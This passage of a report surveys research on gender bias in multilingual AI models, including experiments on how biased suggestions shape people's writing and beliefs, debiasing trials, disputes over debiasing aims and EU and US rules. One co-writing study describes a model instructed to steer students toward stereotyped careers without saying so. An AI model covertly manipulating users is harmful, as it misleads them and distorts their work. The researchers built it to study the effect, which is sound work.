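The share of choices that went to men of any race rose from 53.7% to 58.4%. Most of White men's gain therefore came from women's share, but Asian women lost 3.1 points and White women only 0.5, so gender alone does not explain the effect. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change. As with the wigmakers, people made their choices soon after seeing the pictures, and the paper does not establish how long the effect lasts.

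### Writing with biased suggestions

AI can also influence people while they write. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2026) analysed 2,865 short English stories by 414 people of various nationalities. Some wrote unaided, while others could choose from up to three suggested next words, as on a phone keyboard. The researchers instructed Llama 2 to suggest words that either followed or contradicted a stereotype. The table shows how many male characters people wrote for each female one.

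| Character | No suggestions | Stereotyped suggestions | Counter-stereotyped suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |

Stereotyped suggestions had no statistically significant effect. The increase for presidents was large, but only 74 people wrote without suggestions. Their ratio of 14.7 came from 44 male presidents and three female ones, so one or two more women would have changed it greatly. Counter-stereotyped suggestions had significant effects, but men remained more common even when every gendered suggestion referred to a woman. People rejected those suggestions more often than stereotyped ones.

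A chatbot that writes whole passages may have more influence than one that suggests single words. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, a study from Brac University in Bangladesh, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 students to write a career plan for an invented graduate, whose description varied only in name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some used Llama 3.3 70B with neutral instructions, and others used the same model with instructions to recommend gender-stereotyped jobs without saying so.

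The researchers measured the share of sentences that described the graduate as independent or ambitious. When students wrote alone, this share was 12 percentage points higher in essays about men than in essays about women. The gap was 24 points with the biased model and 3 with the neutral one. With the biased model, essays about women contained fewer such sentences, while essays about men hardly changed. The neutral model may have reduced the students' own bias, but with about 20 essays per gender in each group, the difference between 12 and 3 points could be due to chance.

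The experiment shows that a deliberately biased model can affect people's writing, but it doesn't show that chatbots normally do so. Hossain and colleagues also describe a German-language study by Wambsganss and colleagues that found no transfer of bias to people's writing, probably because its writing assistant had no measurable bias.

### Changing impressions of a job candidate

*Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026) measured participants' impressions and decisions as well as their writing, because text written with an assistant does not necessarily show what the writer believes. In the experiment, 672 Americans assessed the résumés of "Jennifer" and "John" for a job as a financial analyst. An assistant suggested phrases that described Jennifer as competent, as warm or in neutral terms, while its suggestions for John were always neutral.

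| Suggestions for Jennifer | How much more salary John was offered | Would hire Jennifer | Would enjoy working with Jennifer more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $984 | 41.5% | 67% |
| Warm | $671 | 39.7% | 71% |
| Competent | $356 | 44.6% | 57% |

The salary gap was $356 with the competent descriptions, compared with $984 under neutral suggestions. The published test statistics imply a p-value of about 0.16 for that reduction, so it could be chance. The differences in hiring were not significant either. Liu and colleagues conclude that the competent descriptions eliminated the salary gap because $356 was not significantly different from zero, but the relevant comparison is with the $984 gap.

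The drop in how many people would prefer to work with Jennifer was statistically significant. The researchers interpret it as a possible backlash against women who depart from the norm of being warm. Describing a woman in less stereotyped terms can therefore improve some judgements of her and worsen others. The stereotyped suggestions did not widen the salary gap.

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence that AI can strengthen a stereotype. In four experiments, 782 people chose traits to describe strangers in photographs, first alone and then with what they believed was AI advice. Stereotyped advice made their choices more stereotyped. Advice that went against the stereotype reversed the bias, though it was less persuasive.

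In two of the experiments, the advice was a pair of traits the researchers selected. In the others, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 turned selected traits into a written description, which made the counter-stereotyped advice more persuasive. Participants saw the advice while making their choices, so these results measure its immediate influence, not a lasting change in attitudes.

### The links in a feedback loop

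In the proposed feedback loop, gender norms shape training data, the data shape a model, and the model's outputs shape people's beliefs. People then produce new text and images that the next model learns from. Researchers have tested these links separately, and the evidence is much stronger for some links than for others.

| Link | Main evidence | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Norms to data | Correlations, which cannot establish the cause | Images in 52 countries, text in 25 languages |
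| Data to model | Retraining on altered text | English |
| Model to outputs | Tests of finished models | Dozens of languages, but few with little text online |
| Outputs to beliefs | Randomised experiments, mostly with immediate effects | Mainly the United States |
| Outputs to people's writing | Co-writing experiments | An international online sample, students in the Brac University study |
| New writing to the next model | Not part of these experiments | None |

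Glickman and Sharot's task with faces covers one pass from people to AI and back. They did not train a second network on the answers of people influenced by the first, so the experiment does not test whether bias grows with each new model.

Whether a loop strengthens a norm depends on how the outputs compare with what people already believe. Suppose people think that 70% of engineers are men, and seeing a model's pictures moves their estimate a tenth of the way towards what the pictures show. The estimate rises to 72% if 90% of the pictured engineers are men, and falls to 68% if half are. Repeated exposure could add to either shift, but if the estimate returns to 70% before people write anything new, the change will not reach the next model's training data.

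Some models now depict more women than men in stories or pictures, so the same process could weaken the assumption that people are male by default, even if it preserves stereotypes about particular jobs.

The most skewed search results came from countries such as Hungary and Turkey, but the experiment showed pages with the same share of men to Americans. A Turkish participant might find such a page unremarkable and hardly change their beliefs, or might see similar pages so often that the effects accumulate. An experiment lasting a few minutes in the United States can't distinguish between these possibilities.

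## Trials of remedies and the dispute over their aim

Developers can try to reduce gender bias by changing the training text, training a finished model further, or adding instructions to its prompts. Instructions are the easiest to apply, but those that asked for balance made most of the models in the World Bank team's study overcorrect towards women. The other two remedies change the model itself, and most research on them concerns English. A survey that Tumurchuluun and colleagues cite found comparatively few experiments on reducing bias in multiple languages.

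### Gender-swapped copies of the training text

Counterfactual data augmentation adds gender-swapped copies of sentences to a model's training data. A developer lists pairs of words, such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress". A program then copies every sentence that contains any of these words and replaces each listed word with its partner.

If a corpus has 70 sentences that refer to an engineer as "he" and 30 that use "she", adding a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped brings both totals to 100. A model that fits the new text well will give each pronoun a probability of 0.5. The method's target is therefore an equal split, regardless of how many engineers are women.

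Swapping pronouns changes nothing in languages with one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so a developer has to swap names or nouns instead. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had to discard 37 machine-translated test items, 14 of them in Swahili, because the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped versions had become identical.

Languages with grammatical gender have the opposite problem, because changing one word means changing others. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, illustrate this with a Spanish sentence meaning "The German engineer is very skilled":

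| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | El ingeniero alemán es muy experto. |
| Only the noun swapped | El ingeniera alemán es muy experto. |
| Correct feminine version | La ingeniera alemana es muy experta. |

Four of the six words have to change. The verb *es* stays the same, but in Hebrew many verbs would change too.

The researchers wrote a program that does this in four steps. It finds which words in the sentence depend on which, changes the gender of one noun, works out which other words must now change, and rewrites them. For the third step, it scores how well the grammatical labels of each linked pair of words agree, multiplies the scores, and looks for the combination of labels with the highest product. An extra factor favours leaving words as they are.

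The program produced the right form for 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. These figures are misleadingly high because most words in a sentence don't need to change. It found only about 74% of the necessary gender changes in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew. In a sentence about a man who is *un ingeniero y escritor* ("an engineer and writer"), it may change *ingeniero* to the feminine and leave *escritor* masculine, because it doesn't recognize that both words refer to the same person.

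The corrected copies still worked better than simple swapping. Zmigrod and colleagues trained small language models on Wikipedia text and compared how likely they found *el ingeniero bueno* ("the good engineer", masculine) and *la ingeniera buena*. If the published likelihoods are natural logarithms, they convert as follows:

| Training text | Masculine phrase compared with feminine | Ungrammatical *el ingeniera bueno* compared with *el ingeniero bueno* |
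|---|---|---|
| Original | 41 times as likely | About 1/100 as likely |
| With simple swaps | 47 times as likely | Twice as likely |
| With grammatical swaps | 7 times as likely | About 1/150 as likely |

Swapping gendered words without correcting the surrounding grammar taught the model ungrammatical Spanish and did not make it more likely to write about a female engineer. Swapping that kept sentences grammatical shrank the gender gap across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian by an average factor of 2.5 on the logarithmic scale, from 1.2 in Italian to 5 in Spanish.

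Few languages have the tools for this kind of correction. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, Galea and Borg (2025) tried simple swapping in Maltese with 193 word pairs. In a sample of 200 altered sentences, 25.5% contained grammatical errors, and the full set was too large to fix by hand. They then tested how often two models preferred a stereotyped sentence to its counterpart, where 50% is ideal. The Maltese-only model clearly improved, from 55.4% to 49.2%. The multilingual model went from 51.2% to 48.8%, which Galea and Borg count as a reduction in bias, although the new score is as far from 50% as the old one.

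### Whether English debiasing carries over

If a remedy applied in English also worked in other languages, developers would not need word lists and grammar tools for each one. Vashishtha, Ahuja and Sitaram (2023), in *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings*, tested whether remedies carry over between languages in XLM-R, a multilingual model from 2019 that fills in missing words. They took 20,000 English Wikipedia sentences on Indian subjects, swapped the genders, and translated the results into six Indian languages. Translating after the swap avoids most of the agreement problem, although a translation system can add its own errors and gender defaults.

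The test compares how a model completes sentences about people with male and female names. Scores range from 0, when no completion shows a gendered association, to 1, when every completion does.

| Language of the swapped text | Score in English | Average score in six Indian languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| English | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| The tested language | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| The tested language and English | – | 0.78 |
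| All six Indian languages | 0.73 | 0.77 |

English text reduced the score by 0.17 in English but by only 0.04 in the Indian languages, and it had no effect in Hindi. Adding text in the tested language helped, as did combining the Indian languages. Vashishtha and colleagues attribute the benefit of combining languages to shared culture, but the combined sets were also larger, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of related languages from that of more text.

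Transfer looked somewhat better between European languages. In *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023) tested five remedies on mBERT, Google's multilingual version of BERT, in English, French, German and Dutch. The best one reduced bias by 13% on average. It estimates a bias direction in the model's internal representations and removes it, much like subtracting the gender direction from a word embedding. Applying it in English brought the German score from 9.3 to 6.6 points away from the ideal and the Dutch score from 17.7 to 15.1, but the English score worsened from 6.1 to 7.8.

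Augmentation did not improve scores on average in that study, and it sometimes overcorrected. The scores combine gender, race and religion and come from samples of 40 sentence pairs. A single pair shifts a score by 2.5 points, and most of the changes are no larger than that.

The same remedy can have opposite effects on two similar models. In *Multiple-Debias*, Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured gender bias as the distance from 50% on translated sentence pairs. In Spanish, ordinary augmentation worsened mBERT's score from 4.3 to 22.8 but improved XLM-R's from 8.6 to 0.3. A version that combined swapped text from five languages gave steadier results, with scores of 3.8 for mBERT and 3.3 for XLM-R.

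Liang and colleagues conclude that multilingual methods work better than single-language ones, but for augmentation this holds only on mBERT. On XLM-R, single-language augmentation had the better (lower) average across the four languages tested, 3.2 against 4.7. They trained with only one random seed, so another run might have given a different ranking.

### Post-training of multilingual chat models

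These older models fill in blanks, but people now mostly use models that converse. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) post-trained four such models (Aya 23, Aya Expanse, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters) on English data. They excluded three others that too often replied in the wrong language even before post-training.

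One method trained the models on about 95,000 sentences written to counter bias. The other, direct preference optimisation, used 1,100 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and trained the models to favour the better one. The first method reduced bias in other languages on all three tests in nearly every case. The second worked mainly for the two Aya models, perhaps because its dataset was small.

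The first method also damaged the models considerably. After training, they answered fewer knowledge questions correctly, wrote less varied text, and more often failed to write in the language of the prompt. A less biased answer in English may be no improvement for someone who wrote to a chatbot in Hindi. Direct preference optimisation made the Aya models' text less fluent but more varied.

Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend debiasing a model in the language people will use, particularly if that language has little training text. Their evidence that the amount of text predicts transfer between languages comes mainly from a parallel experiment on toxic language. For bias, the link was statistically significant in only one model.

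Safety training may also work unevenly across languages in newer commercial models. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 of 4,900 English prompts about social groups and none of the Swahili versions. Choi and colleagues likewise doubt that any single debiasing procedure will work equally well in every language, because models link different attributes to gender in different languages.

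Such rearrangement also makes a remedy's success hard to measure. Kumar compared ten open models in eight languages without trying to debias them. Their average stereotype score was lower in every other language than in English, for example 0.506 in Hindi and 0.536 in English, where 0.5 means no preference. But the models' preferences on individual items were as strong as in English. These preferences followed a different pattern and largely cancelled out in the average. If a debiasing trial reports only an average, readers could mistake rearranged stereotypes for weaker ones.

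### Four possible aims

The trials also depend on assumptions, rarely discussed, about what an unbiased model should produce. The goal of gender swapping is equal numbers, and the ideal result on the sentence-pair tests is a 50% preference. A developer could instead aim to match local statistics or local opinion, or to comply with equality law.

Matching local statistics makes outputs accurate. Someone who asks for a realistic scene on a German building site gets one, and outsiders can check the result against published figures. But discrimination partly shapes the labour market those figures describe, so a model that matches them presents the results of discrimination as normal.

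It can also be unclear which country's statistics count as local. *Cross-Lingual Gender Bias in LLMs through Workplace Scenario Simulations* (2025) compares dialogues in French, German and Russian with job statistics from the United States and the European Union, neither of which covers Russia. A Spanish prompt could come from any of about 20 countries.

Local opinion can fill gaps in the statistics, and using it keeps a foreign company from deciding what is normal in Kenya or India. But local opinion includes prejudice. The UN Development Programme's Gender Social Norms Index uses survey questions on politics, education, work and physical integrity, such as whether men make better business executives. In the 2023 edition, which covers countries with 85% of the world's population, nearly nine in ten people held at least one bias against women, and about half thought men made better political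 leaders. The 2020 edition found biases in every region, but the share of people with at least one bias ranged from about 30% in Sweden to over 99% in Pakistan and Nigeria.

A model's outputs could match what people believe about who does a job without reflecting their views on who should do it. But beliefs about who does a job can strengthen views about who should, and a survey average hides disagreement between women and men, or between cities and villages.

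Using equal shares of women and men requires no national benchmark. It also has some experimental support, since balanced pages of image results made Americans more likely to expect a woman in an unfamiliar job. But equal shares can misrepresent the facts. A history of the papacy with equal numbers of women and men would mislead readers, as Gemini's images of female popes did.

Equality law has a legitimacy that a company's own preferences lack, because legislatures made it and courts can enforce it. It also gives the clearest answer for hiring, pay and services, where two applicants who differ only in gender should get the same treatment, whatever the gender balance of the workforce. But it offers little guidance on how many fictional engineers should be women, and its protections differ from country to country.

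The choice is therefore easiest where a system makes decisions about people. A recruitment tool that favoured men because most engineers are men would match the statistics but still discriminate. A question about how many engineers are women should be answered with the statistics. The main dispute is over stories and pictures for which the user has neither specified a gender nor asked for realism.

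Some products avoid choosing one of these targets. Google's paired translations let the user pick the gender, and Meta's Variance Reduction System uses the make-up of each ad's eligible audience as its target. Neither approach is easy to apply to a story with a dozen characters.

### CEDAW and the objection to exported norms

International law gives a reason not to treat existing norms as the target. The Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW), which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1979, has 189 parties. Article 5 requires them to take appropriate measures to modify social and cultural patterns of conduct in order to eliminate prejudices and practices based on stereotyped roles for men and women.

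The UN convention on discrimination against women (CEDAW) places duties on governments, not AI companies, although Article 2 requires governments to act against discrimination by enterprises. The United States, where many of the largest developers are based, signed the convention in 1980 but never ratified it. Article 5 supports moving away from stereotypes but sets no numerical target, so a model could move away from them by making either 30% or 50% of the engineers it writes about women.

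Critics object that if developers in a few countries decide how far remedies should go, they set norms for everyone else. In *Akal Badi ya Bias*, a study of gender bias in Hindi technology, Hada, Diddee and colleagues (2024) argue that definitions from the Global North should not be used to judge situations in the Global South. India's position on CEDAW shows how sensitive this is. When it accepted Article 5, it declared that it would apply the provision in keeping with its policy of not interfering in any community's personal affairs without that community's initiative and consent.

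The objection is a good argument against a single worldwide setting, but a weaker one for leaving models alone. An uncorrected model also carries norms from elsewhere, through English training text and the people who rated its answers. Most of the countries whose norms a remedy might affect are parties to CEDAW, which did not come from a few technology companies. The objection does support giving the people concerned a say in what counts as bias and how to correct it.

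### Tests built with local people

Hada and colleagues found that consulting people takes more than translating a questionnaire. They first held a workshop in Lucknow, in northern India, with 14 women aged 18 to 24, most of them university students. Hindi has no exact equivalent of "bias" in this sense. The usual words mean something closer to discrimination, favouritism or exclusion, so the facilitators used role play and a story about two frogs. Participants called the female frog afraid and weak and the male brave and curious, though some also called him stupid. The women produced more than 80 sentences illustrating gender bias but did not agree on a definition.

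The second study, in Kannauj district, involved 15 women from low-income rural communities. Two-thirds came from households earning less than about $144 a month. The women saw four sentences at a time and chose the most and least biased. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written the sentences in English, and people had translated them into Hindi.

Agreement between the women was 0.08 on a scale where 0 means chance level, and only 0.11 after the researchers removed answers given in under 30 seconds. In 30% of answers, a woman chose the same sentence as both most and least biased. Interviews pointed to poor online training, a confusing task and overly formal Hindi. A review then found that about 30% of the sentences did not fit life in rural India, including some that mentioned cowboys, dating or Thanksgiving. The low agreement therefore mainly reflects the use of a task designed for other people, and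 it is weak evidence about what these women consider biased.

Projects in Latin America have had local people write the material. HESEIA, a dataset of social biases, involved 5,690 people in work that researchers designed with schools. *SESGO* (2025) builds 4,156 Spanish prompts, some adapted from the American test BBQ, around common sayings that carry stereotypes. For *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2025) had 83 participants from 15 countries judge each other's entries and add new ones, producing 4,789 associations between nationalities and attributes.

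Results on LACES give a reason to test remedies on local material. When the researchers asked models to identify invalid assumptions before answering, measured bias fell by 95% on BBQ but by only 43% on LACES. However, LACES covers nationality, not gender, and some of its entries are facts about food or landmarks. A model that links the drink piscola with Chile is right, so a remedy should not remove that link. Such entries may account for part of the gap.

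Local participants also have blind spots. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated positive stereotypes about their own country as better known (4.27) than negative ones (3.51). Ivetta and colleagues suggest they were protecting their own group's image. Participants in a gender study might similarly play down local sexism. The people who gave these ratings were also an unusual group, recruited through an AI conference workshop and an online hackathon, and 92% of them could read and write English.

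### What EU and US rules require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to making equality law the aim. Article 10 covers high-risk systems, including software for recruitment and for targeting job ads. Providers must examine their training and test data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take measures to prevent and reduce them. The data must also reflect the geographical setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. A CV screener trained only on American applicants could therefore be a problem in Poland even if it treated American women and men alike.

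The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They require developers to document, where applicable, how they detect identifiable biases in training data, but they set no target for the gender balance of stories or pictures.

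In the United States, President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, has a different aim. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that can distort outputs, and defines that ideology to include manipulating how models represent race or sex. One of its examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

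The order does not regulate what companies sell to private customers, but a developer may not want to maintain a separate model for the government. The order also allows ideological judgements that a user asks for or can readily see. A visible option for gender-balanced characters therefore seems safer than a hidden instruction with the same effect.

A hiring tool could comply with both sets of rules by treating identical applicants alike. For open-ended writing, the US order discourages some deliberate adjustments but doesn't define a neutral share of women when the training text is skewed. Neither government has set a figure for how many doctors in a Hindi story should be women, so developers still decide.
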